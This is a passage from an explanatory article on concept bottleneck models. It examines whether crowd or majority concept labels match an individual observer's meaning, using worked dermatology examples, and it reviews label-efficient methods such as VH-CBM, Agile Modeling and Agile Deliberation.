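The majority label switches to "irregular" at 0.5, but this observer applies it only above 0.7, so the two disagree on the 20% of lesions in between. Half of all lesions have the majority label "irregular", and the observer rejects 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of those. A model that reproduced every majority label would have a concept accuracy of 100%, but this observer would see no irregular pigment in 40% of the lesions where the model reported it.

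The observer's corrections would also introduce errors. For a lesion at 0.6, the observer would change "irregular" to "regular". But the final layer learned from lesions below 0.5 what "regular" predicts, so it would treat this lesion as more even than it is.

Hiring more annotators helps correct random mistakes but not differences in cut-offs. The table compares two large pools of annotators. In the first, each annotator shares the observer's cut-off but mislabels a random 20% of lesions. In the second, annotators apply their cut-offs without error, but a third use A's, a third B's and a third C's. For each lesion, the project picks annotators at random and takes a majority vote.

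| Annotators per lesion | Labels the observer rejects: random slips | Labels the observer rejects: different cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | 2% | 20% |

The labels that the observer rejects are scattered between 0.3 and 0.7 with one annotator from the mixed pool, but nearly all fall between 0.5 and 0.7 with many. Adding annotators to the vote removes rejected labels below 0.5 and adds exactly as many above it, so the total number of rejected labels stays the same.

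### Telling an error from a difference of meaning

Kappa does not distinguish these two pools either. A and B agree on 80% of lesions, B and C on 80%, and A and C on 60%, an average of 73%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.47, close to the 0.42 that five dermatologists reached on atypical pigment networks. Nobody made an error, but the formula κ = (1 − 2e)² would give each annotator an error rate of 16%.

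Having annotators label the same lesions twice is a more informative check, because they will probably correct many of their slips, while a difference in cut-offs will persist. Asking them to rank lesions from most to least even is another, because A, B and C would all produce the same ranking.

People who judge by different criteria would rank the lesions differently. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) distinguish disagreement over criteria, which they call ambiguity, from disagreement over cut-offs, which they call vagueness. People may disagree about whether hiking or darts is the better example of a sport because some care about physical effort and others about rules. They may also all judge by effort but require different amounts of it to call something a sport. Verheyen and Storms found evidence of both kinds of disagreement in people's judgements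 about eight everyday categories.

Suppose annotator A calls pigment irregular if its colour is uneven, B if its spacing is uneven, and C if either is. If uneven colour and uneven spacing each occur independently in half of the lesions, the majority label will be "irregular" for the 75% of lesions with at least one of them. An observer who looks only at colour would reject that label for the 25% of lesions where only the spacing is uneven. The majority label also breaks the no-mixing condition, because a change in spacing can change the label while the colour stays the same.

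Different cut-offs, by contrast, satisfy both conditions, because the majority label depends only on unevenness and never falls as unevenness rises. The formal definition is therefore too lenient for this case, although Marconato and colleagues note that an application can tighten the monotonicity condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the obvious way to do this is to require the model and the observer to switch from "no" to "yes" at the same point.

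A model that output the unevenness itself would be less of a problem, because the observer could disregard scores below 0.7. Keeping the individual votes would also help, since C's labels match the observer's perfectly, but nobody could know to choose C without some judgements from the observer.

Whether a label is an error can depend on whose definition applies. The crowd workers who called a rufous belly red were wrong by birdwatchers' standards but not by the standards of everyday English. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* (2019) makes the general point that people can use a vague term in different ways without anyone being mistaken.

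### When a model matches every label

Even if the labels express the observer's meaning exactly and the model reproduces all of them, the model may not be aligned, because the labels leave some of its behaviour undetermined.

One possibility is leakage, where a score falls on the correct side of the cut-off but still carries extra information. In 2021, soon after CBMs appeared, Margeloiu and colleagues showed that a CBM can meet its training goals with concept predictions that do not correspond to meaningful evidence in the input (recounted in Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*).

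In 2022, Havasi and colleagues attributed leakage to using graded scores for yes-or-no properties. Marconato and colleagues instead attributed it to scores that depend on something other than the property they represent, which breaks the no-mixing condition. For example, a graded veil score causes no leakage if it depends only on the veil.

They measure leakage with an answer that depends only on factors that the concepts should not contain:

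Λ = (best average log-probability of the correct answer, using the concepts) − (the same, without the concepts).

In the earlier odd-or-even test with handwritten digits, the model was right 69% of the time. About half of the digits were odd, so guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. A classifier that is right 69% of the time and always reports a probability of 0.69 scores 0.69 × log 0.69 + 0.31 × log 0.31 = −0.62. Λ is therefore at least 0.07, out of a maximum of 0.69.

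Marconato and colleagues prove that an aligned model has no leakage. They also conclude that a model with Λ = 0 has no information about the omitted factors, but this step applies the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. By that inequality, the concepts carry at most as much information about the answer as about the factors that determine it, so they can carry information about the factors even when they carry none about the answer. Suppose that a veil score also varies with redness, but the answer used in the leakage test depends only on the lesion's size. Λ could then be zero even though the score mixes two properties.

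Labels also cannot separate concepts that always occur together. Suppose every labelled lesion has either both a veil and irregular streaks or neither. The model's "veil" value could follow the veil, the streaks, the presence of both or the presence of either, and all four rules would match every label. The rules differ only on lesions with just one of the two signs, and the dataset has none.

CUB has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its 112 concepts allow 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations, but at most 200 occur in the labels because they are set by a vote within each species. A "black wing" value could therefore follow some other feature of the same species without contradicting any label. Debole and colleagues give an example with faces, in which the concept "bangs" also contains information about hair colour. Such a concept may behave unpredictably when someone with bangs has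 an unusual hair colour.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns the shape and size of white figures on a black background from correct labels. Every figure in the training data is centred. If figures later appear near two opposite corners, it may be possible to tell from the shape and size scores which corner a figure is near. The training labels could not have prevented this, because position never varied in training. GlanceNets, a kind of CBM that Marconato and others introduced in 2022, are designed to detect such inputs and withhold a prediction.

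### Looking inside the network

Huang and colleagues tested whether models with similar concept accuracy also use similar internal features. An image network contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. They sorted filters with similar activity into 16 groups and measured how strongly each filter's activity correlated with each concept's labels. This gave two scores:

- Group coherence is high if the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept.
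- Concept coverage is high if the filters relevant to a concept are mostly in one group.

The concept integrity score is the square root of their product. On CUB, an ordinary CBM had a concept accuracy of 90.8% and an integrity score of 0.50. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, had a concept accuracy of 91.5% but an integrity score of only 0.36. Huang and colleagues also trained a CBM with an extra loss that rewards similar activity within each group of filters. Its concept accuracy was 90.6%, and its integrity score was 0.62.

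They then removed the backgrounds from the test photographs. The table shows the results for AwA2, the collection of animal photographs.

| Model | Concepts correct: original, no background | Animal correct: original, no background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 93.3%, 90.2% | 75.4%, 45.2% |
| CBM with the extra loss | 93.5%, 90.9% | 75.9%, 54.2% |

On the original photographs, the two models had almost the same task accuracy and concept accuracy. Without backgrounds, the ordinary CBM lost 30 points of task accuracy and the other model lost 22. The models therefore depended on the background to different degrees, despite their similar concept accuracy. But some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar appearance of cut-out animals.

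The result comes from one training run per model, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that higher integrity caused the smaller loss. The integrity score also depends on the number of groups. On CUB, the score for the CBM with the extra loss ranged from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64. Concepts that occur together can also raise the score.

Even a reliable integrity score could not show that a model's concepts match an observer's, because Huang and colleagues calculate the score from the same labels that train the model. If those labels put the cut-off for "irregular" at 0.5 and the observer would put it elsewhere, the model's filters could be perfectly organised around the labelled concept without matching the observer's.

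### Is approximate alignment enough?

Marconato and colleagues accept that alignment need not be perfect. They argue that slight differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication, and that concepts that never appear in an explanation need no alignment. For example, a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones has to share the observer's concept of "red", but perhaps not of "blue".

How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the use. A birdwatcher may not mind if a model calls some dark brown wings black, but a mismatch on 20% of lesions could change many diagnoses. The mismatch rate can also be higher when counting only the concepts that appear in explanations. If the skin classifier's explanations list only the signs that are present, the observer disagrees with 40% of the statements about irregular pigment, even though the mismatch across all lesions is 20%.

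Marconato and colleagues cite Marti and colleagues to show that people communicate well without fully agreeing on meanings. But Marti and colleagues also found that people tend to believe, wrongly, that others share their meanings, and they think differences in meaning probably hinder political and social debate. An observer who assumed that the model's meaning of "irregular" matched their own would have no reason to check it.

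*Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing the same concepts. But people in a conversation can ask each other what a word means, and most CBMs don't allow this. Approximate alignment may well be enough, but someone still has to measure how close it is for the particular observer.

### Should the observer defer to a profession?

Sometimes the observer should change rather than the model. Dermatologists define a patch as a flat area more than 1 cm across, so a medical student who calls a 5 mm mark a patch is wrong. Adapting the model to the student would preserve the mistake. *Avoiding Conflict* describes a division of linguistic labour, in which people understand different words in depth because they do different work. On this view, non-experts should defer to experts on what technical terms mean.

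This is a good reason to use terms with a settled definition, and printing the definition beside the explanation may be all the student needs. But the explanation will mislead the student until they learn that definition, so correct labels alone are not enough. A patient who has no concept of "intraepithelial" needs either a longer explanation or one that uses a different concept.

To defer to someone, the observer also needs a definition precise enough to follow. "More than 1 cm across" is precise, but "irregular" does not specify how much unevenness counts, and specialists agree only moderately on many such signs. If A, B and C are all trained dermatologists, the observer has no reason to defer to B just because B's cut-off is in the middle.

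### Systems with many users

A hospital cannot easily train a separate skin classifier for each of its doctors. Suppose that a third of them have a cut-off of 0.3, a third 0.5 and a third 0.7. If the labels switch at t, the average share of lesions on which a doctor disagrees is

(|t − 0.3| + |t − 0.5| + |t − 0.7|) / 3.

This is lowest at t = 0.5, at 13%, and would be 20% at t = 0.3 or 0.7. The majority vote therefore gives these doctors the best single set of labels, but two-thirds of them still reject a fifth of those labels.

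A project can therefore have good reasons to use labels that fit no individual perfectly. This is consistent with the claim by Marconato and colleagues, which concerns a specific observer. The benefit depends on whether the annotators resemble the users. If the annotators have a mixture of cut-offs but every user is a specialist with a cut-off of 0.7, the majority label is wrong for every user on 20% of lesions.

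### The observer's own labels

Labels from the observer do not guarantee that a model learns the observer's concepts either. The set of labels is finite, so a model trained on it can still show leakage, confuse concepts that always occur together, or behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs.

People are also inconsistent. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019, *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*) asked 60 students to judge 132 pairs of items and categories, such as whether chess is a sport, in two separate sessions. The students often changed their answers, and the researchers attributed several of these changes to students using different criteria in the two sessions. The formal account treats H as fixed, but a person's concepts may change from one day to the next.

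Even so, the observer's own labels can remove a mismatch that shared labels leave in place. Suppose the observer always applies the cut-off of 0.7 and labels 50 random lesions, and the model can measure unevenness. The researcher then sets the model's cut-off halfway between the most uneven lesion the observer called regular and the least uneven one the observer called irregular. With n labels, the model and the observer disagree on average about roughly 1/(2n) of lesions, or 1% for 50 labels. With majority labels from A, B and C, they would still disagree about 20% of lesions even if a million were labelled.

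An observer's inconsistency limits how closely a model can match their labels. If the observer's cut-off drifts evenly between 0.65 and 0.75, no model with a fixed cut-off can get the average disagreement below 2.5%. The observer would contradict their own earlier labels on about 3% of lesions, so asking for a closer match would make little sense.

### How much of the claim survives

No source of labels can guarantee one observer's concepts, including specialists and the observer. The lack of a guarantee alone is therefore no reason to prefer one source to another.

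Shared labels can match an observer's concepts, as the majority labels match B's exactly, but the labels alone are not enough to tell whether they do. If the two differ, collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not remove the difference, and high concept accuracy does not reveal it.

To detect the difference, the observer must judge some lesions, though perhaps not many. If the observer rejects 20% of the labels, checking 20 random lesions would reveal at least one disagreement about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). A single disagreement could be a slip, so the observer would need to recheck the disputed lesions. Marconato and colleagues leave open how to estimate alignment without a full set of the observer's labels.

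## Combining machine labels with a few human labels

A project that needs labels from the observer will want to ask for as few as possible. Marconato and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, though they test neither. A project can train the concept extractor on generic labels, such as those from crowd workers or a language model, and then adjust it with a few of the observer's labels. It can also ask the observer only about the concepts that fit worst. A project could alternate between the two.

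### Adjusting a general model to one person

Adjustment saves effort only if the generic labels contain most of the information needed to recover the observer's concept. For example, if the model outputs the pigment's unevenness and the observer calls pigment irregular above 0.7, only the cut-off is missing, and a few well-chosen questions are enough to find it.

The researcher first shows a lesion at 0.5. The observer calls it regular, so the cut-off must be higher. The observer then calls the lesion at 0.75 irregular, 0.63 regular, 0.69 regular and 0.72 irregular. After five answers, the cut-off must lie between 0.69 and 0.72, which is about as precise as the result from 50 random lesions. One careless answer would send the search in the wrong direction, so researchers on a real project would ask some questions twice.

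Now suppose that the generic labels switch at 0.5 and the model outputs only "regular" or "irregular". It labels lesions at 0.6 and 0.9 both "irregular". The observer accepts that label for only one of them, but a rule based only on the model's output can't distinguish the two. Asking the observer more questions would not help, so the researcher would have to retrain the extractor on the photographs, which takes many more labels.

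Most extractors output a probability even when trained on yes-or-no labels, and that probability may be lower for a lesion at 0.6 than for one at 0.9. These graded scores make leakage possible, but they can also make personal adjustment easy.

### Finding the concepts that fit worst

To ask only about the worst concepts, a researcher must first know which ones they are. With a fully labelled sample, the researcher can fit a linear model that predicts the observer's concepts from the model's. If each of the model's concepts accurately predicts exactly one of the observer's, the two sets are aligned. Marconato and colleagues point out that this test can reject an aligned concept whose score rises along a curve instead of a straight line. They prefer separate checks for mixing and monotonicity, which also require labels.

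A spot check gives a rough estimate of the share of a concept's labels that the observer would reject. If the true share is 20%, a check of 20 random lesions has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A check of this size is enough to find a concept with a 50% mismatch, but it would often make a concept with a 10% mismatch look worse than one with a 20% mismatch.

### Spreading a few labels through an embedding space

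VH-CBM, the hybrid model from *Concepts Worth Having*, takes embeddings from a VLM instead of labels. Debole and colleagues argue that a VLM can misjudge a concept in a single image and still place similar images close together. The model works in four steps:

1. The VLM computes an embedding of every image.
2. A person labels the concepts in a small number of images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process uses those labels to estimate the concept in all other images.
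4. A linear final layer learns to predict the answer from the estimates. This step uses the whole training set, which needs answers but no further concept labels.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few known values, on the assumption that nearby points have similar values. VH-CBM measures how closely two images' values should be related by

K = α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where d is the distance between their embeddings, α sets how widely the values vary, and ρ sets how far a label's influence reaches.

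Suppose a person has labelled one lesion as having a veil, recorded as 1, and the estimate without any labels is 0. With α = ρ = 1, the estimate for another lesion is K, with a standard deviation of √(1 − K²).

| Distance from the labelled lesion | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The model predicts a veil for lesions close to the labelled one. Far from it, the estimate returns to the starting value, and the uncertainty is almost as large as if there were no labels. When there are more labels, each estimate combines all of them. Training sets α, ρ and the starting value. For a concept with several options, such as the colour of a floor, VH-CBM computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so strong evidence for red lowers the probability of blue.

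VH-CBM also uses the uncertainty to choose what to ask next. In each round, it draws 95 random images and asks about the image-concept pairs with the most uncertain estimates. With CelebA's 39 concepts, it asks about 2,340 of the 3,705 pairs, the same number of judgements as labelling 60 images completely. Drawing the images at random first prevents the questions from clustering on a few near-identical pictures.

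Spreading labels by similarity is an older idea. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes training on a small set of images with concept labels and a larger set without them. According to a summary in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the method gives each unlabelled image provisional labels based on how close its features are to those of labelled images. It then refines these labels using heatmaps that compare each concept with different parts of the image. A Gaussian process also estimates how far to trust each label it spreads.

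### Results with 340 labelled images

Debole and colleagues tested VH-CBM on Shapes3d, CelebA, CUB and Derma, a collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion images. They started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, ending at 340, which is between 0.7% and 7% of the training images, depending on the dataset. They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

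They also tried embeddings from both CLIP and DINOv3, a network trained on images without text (not the Grounding DINO detector). The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, averaged over the "present" and "absent" classes. A model that marked every concept absent would score roughly 0.45.

| Model | Images with human concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Derma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
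| Ordinary CBM | all | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary CBM | 340 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Best of three VLM-only CBMs | none | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 340 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

On every dataset, VH-CBM beat both the models without human labels and the ordinary CBM with equally few labels. Its final answers were about as good as those of the fully supervised CBM or better. The gain was largest on CUB, where VH-CBM had an F1 of 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the fully supervised CBM.

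DINOv3 worked about as well as CLIP, even though it cannot measure whether a phrase fits an image. The models were therefore useful here for measuring which images are alike, and the meaning of the concepts came entirely from the person.

On CUB and Derma, the best VH-CBM scored higher than the CBM trained on all the labels. But the CBM used ResNet18, a much smaller and older network, so the result doesn't show that fewer labels are better. A fairer comparison is a linear probe trained on the same embeddings as VH-CBM with every available label. On CUB with CLIP, VH-CBM came within about 3 points of that probe.

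A linear probe trained on 340 images is also a strong competitor. With DINOv3, it matched or slightly outperformed VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma, perhaps because a straight boundary in the embedding space separates those concepts. VH-CBM did better in the other six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding, but it selected which labels to request, while the probe was trained on randomly chosen images. When VH-CBM also used random images, it outperformed the probe in only four of the eight combinations at the final stage, although it did so in more of them with fewer labels. A project with a few hundred labelled images could reasonably try the probe first.

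The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. A model is calibrated if, for instance, a concept is present in about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7. Debole and colleagues sort the n predictions by score and calculate

C_k = (1/n) Σ (outcome_j − predicted probability_j), over the first k predictions.

The calibration error is the range of C_k. If a model always predicts 0.9 for a concept that is present in 60% of images, the error is about 0.3. VH-CBM's error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset. With CLIP, the probe's error was 0.02 on Shapes3d and 0.07 on Derma, but 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB.

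The comparison with ordinary CBMs is less informative. The fully supervised model had an error of 0.38 on Shapes3d although it got nearly every concept right, so its probabilities must have been on the correct side of the cut-off but badly scaled. A simple rescaling could probably fix this.

VH-CBM's choice of questions made little difference to its final concept score, although good calibration should improve that choice. With CLIP, asking about the most uncertain pairs raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03 compared with asking about random images. With DINOv3, it changed nothing on CUB and lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.04 on the other datasets. The selection may not be strict enough to matter, since it keeps 63% of the pairs in each random draw.

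### How few is few?

On CUB, labelling 340 photographs takes 38,080 judgements, or about 53 hours at 5 seconds each, which is more work than labelling every species once. Even on CelebA, 340 images take 13,260 judgements, or 18 hours. Grouping related concepts into one question would reduce the time, but few doctors would spend even a day or two labelling images.

CUB also suits this method unusually well. Its labels apply to whole species, so a model that places birds of the same species close together can copy all 112 labels from one photograph to another. The 340 labelled photographs average 1.7 per species. Copying would be harder if labels varied between photographs of the same species, as they do between patients.

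The concepts in Derma are seven types of lesion, and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant. The type largely determines the answer, so an explanation would be little more than "malignant because it is a melanoma". A dermatologist would want to know about visual features such as the veil or the pigment network, and this experiment does not show whether a few human labels are enough to learn those.

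Concept accuracy also recovered faster than the separation between concepts. On CelebA, VH-CBM's disentanglement was 0.40 with CLIP, against 0.75 for the fully supervised CBM. At 0.40, a predicted concept's information is spread over the equivalent of about nine true concepts, compared with two or three at 0.75. The graded scores could also leak information, but Debole and colleagues did not measure this.

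Most importantly for the observer, no individual labelled images for the experiment. The "expert" answers were the datasets' existing labels, including CUB's crowd votes. The experiment shows that VH-CBM can reproduce much of a shared set of labels from a few hundred labelled images. In principle, it could learn one dermatologist's cut-off for uneven pigmentation in the same way, because nobody else's concept labels enter the model. That would work only if the embeddings separate evenly from unevenly pigmented lesions, but Debole and colleagues chose Derma because both kinds of embedding distinguish skin lesions poorly.

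### Asking about features instead of examples

A medical record already consists of named items, so a person can define a concept without labelling any patients. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) builds each concept as a list of these items. A patient has the concept "anxiety" if their record contains at least one item on the anxiety list. Marconato and colleagues cite this method as an example of interactive learning at the level of concepts.

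The person starts each list with one item, such as the code for generalised anxiety. The algorithm then finds the 5% of remaining items that would most improve the model's predictions. From these it proposes the item the person is most likely to accept, based on how often that item occurs in the same records as items already accepted or rejected. If the person accepts the item, the algorithm adds it to the list and refits the final layer.

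The user's veto keeps the concept from changing into whatever predicts the answer. For example, adding "other insomnia" to "anxiety" might improve predictions, but a user who considers insomnia a separate condition would reject it. The finished list is also short enough for the user to check the whole definition.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this with a simulated user. Lage wrote a list of items for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist for the medical ones, and the simulated user accepted any item on the list. The first task used three concepts to predict from the words in restaurant reviews whether a restaurant had a good rating. The second used four concepts to predict from the records of patients with depression whether they would be prescribed an antipsychotic within a year. The algorithm made ten proposals per concept.

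| Method | Restaurants: concepts, answer | Patients: concepts, answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting items | 70.7%, 78.0% | 77.8%, 60.6% |
| Labelling whole records | 61.2%, 75.3% | 59.8%, 58.1% |
| Adjusting a topic model | 59.6%, 81.1% | 64.8%, 61.1% |
| Random forest without concepts | none, 93.5% | none, 67.0% |

Feedback on items gave the most accurate concepts in both tasks. But the reference concepts were also lists of items, the form this method learns, so the test favoured it. The simulated user also never made a mistake. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a real person might accept an item that makes the concept less like their own.

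On the restaurant reviews, using three concepts gives accuracy more than 15 points lower than that of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Users may have to supply more concepts than first come to mind. The method also depends on items that mean something on their own, so it would not transfer directly to photographs, where nobody can say whether a single pixel belongs to the concept "veil".

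### One person's labels against a crowd's

*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) included a study with real users. Fourteen volunteers each trained a classifier for one concept, such as "pie chart" or "gourmet tuna", and decided what that concept covered. The volunteer responsible for "stop sign", for instance, accepted only real signs in traffic and rejected drawings and posters.

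Each volunteer described the concept in a few phrases, including what it was not, such as "canned tuna". CLIP found matching images, and the volunteer marked 100 of them as positive or negative. A small network trained on these marks then selected the 100 images with the least certain predictions from a collection of millions for the volunteer to rate. After five such rounds, the volunteer had rated 600 images. The process took 24 minutes on average, including the computer's time.

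Crowd workers then did the same job, using instructions and examples that the volunteers had written. Three workers judged each image, and the majority answer became the label. The volunteers' judgements of more than 500 other images per concept were the reference labels.

On the seven concepts that were hardest for CLIP, 600 ratings from the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 majority labels from the crowd (9,000 individual judgements). This is the most direct evidence that extra crowd labels can fail to replace a person's own labels, even when the workers have that person's instructions. On some easy concepts, such as hair colouring, the larger set of crowd labels produced the better classifier, as expected when people agree on what a concept means.

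The division into hard and easy concepts is imperfect because it is based on how difficult each concept is for CLIP, not on how much people disagree about it. "Astronaut" and "block tower" counted as hard, although people probably disagree about them less than about gourmet food. The study also had only one volunteer per concept, so it can't separate the effect of the concept from that of the person.

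The classifiers trained on the first 100 personal ratings did worse on average than CLIP with no ratings, and overtook it only after the next 100. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, CLIP alone averaged 0.55 and the final classifiers averaged 0.68, while guessing would average about 0.44. Replacing CLIP with ALIGN, another model trained on images and text, raised the final average to 0.76, so better embeddings can make the same personal labels more useful.

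Stretcu and colleagues also reversed the order that Marconato and colleagues propose. They trained on the volunteer's 600 ratings first and then added 500 images labelled by the crowd, which improved the average result further. Personal and shared labels can therefore complement each other, although this average could hide concepts for which the crowd's labels made the results worse.

At 24 minutes per concept, defining 20 concepts for a CBM would take one person 8 hours. *ReCoG* (2026) is meant to avoid most of this work. It gives a VLM a few example images of each user-defined concept and matches new images to them without training. However, it selects only the best match, while a CBM has to judge every concept separately.

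### When the observer is still deciding

A volunteer who starts rating "healthy food" may not yet know whether a salad with a creamy dressing counts. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five professional content moderators and found that the moderators refine a definition by looking for borderline images. The researchers built a system to support this and tested it with non-experts in 18 sessions of 90 minutes each.

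A language model first divides the concept into narrower ones, such as "fresh fruit" and "fried fast food", and the user decides which to include. The system then searches for images that the current definition leaves unclear. The user labels them and explains any disagreement with the classifier, for example that a light drizzle of dressing is acceptable but a lot of cream is not. The language model proposes new wordings, and the system keeps the one that best helps a VLM reproduce all of the user's labels so far.

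This system has a language model describe borderline cases in words and then searches for matching pictures. It does this instead of choosing images by the classifier's uncertainty, as VH-CBM does, because Wang and colleagues argue that a VLM may be confident about an image that people find ambiguous. If a group of images has led to useful corrections, the system shows the user more of that kind.

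The resulting classifiers had F1 scores 7.5% higher than those from a method that divided up the concept automatically, and more than 3% higher than when participants refined the definition by hand. Participants also reported a clearer understanding of their own concept. Some of the gain may have come from users adopting distinctions the system suggested, since the process that trains the classifier also changes what they mean by the concept.

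The result is a written definition, including borderline cases, that the observer has approved. A second doctor could read it and see where their own cut-off differs, which they could not learn from yes-or-no labels alone.
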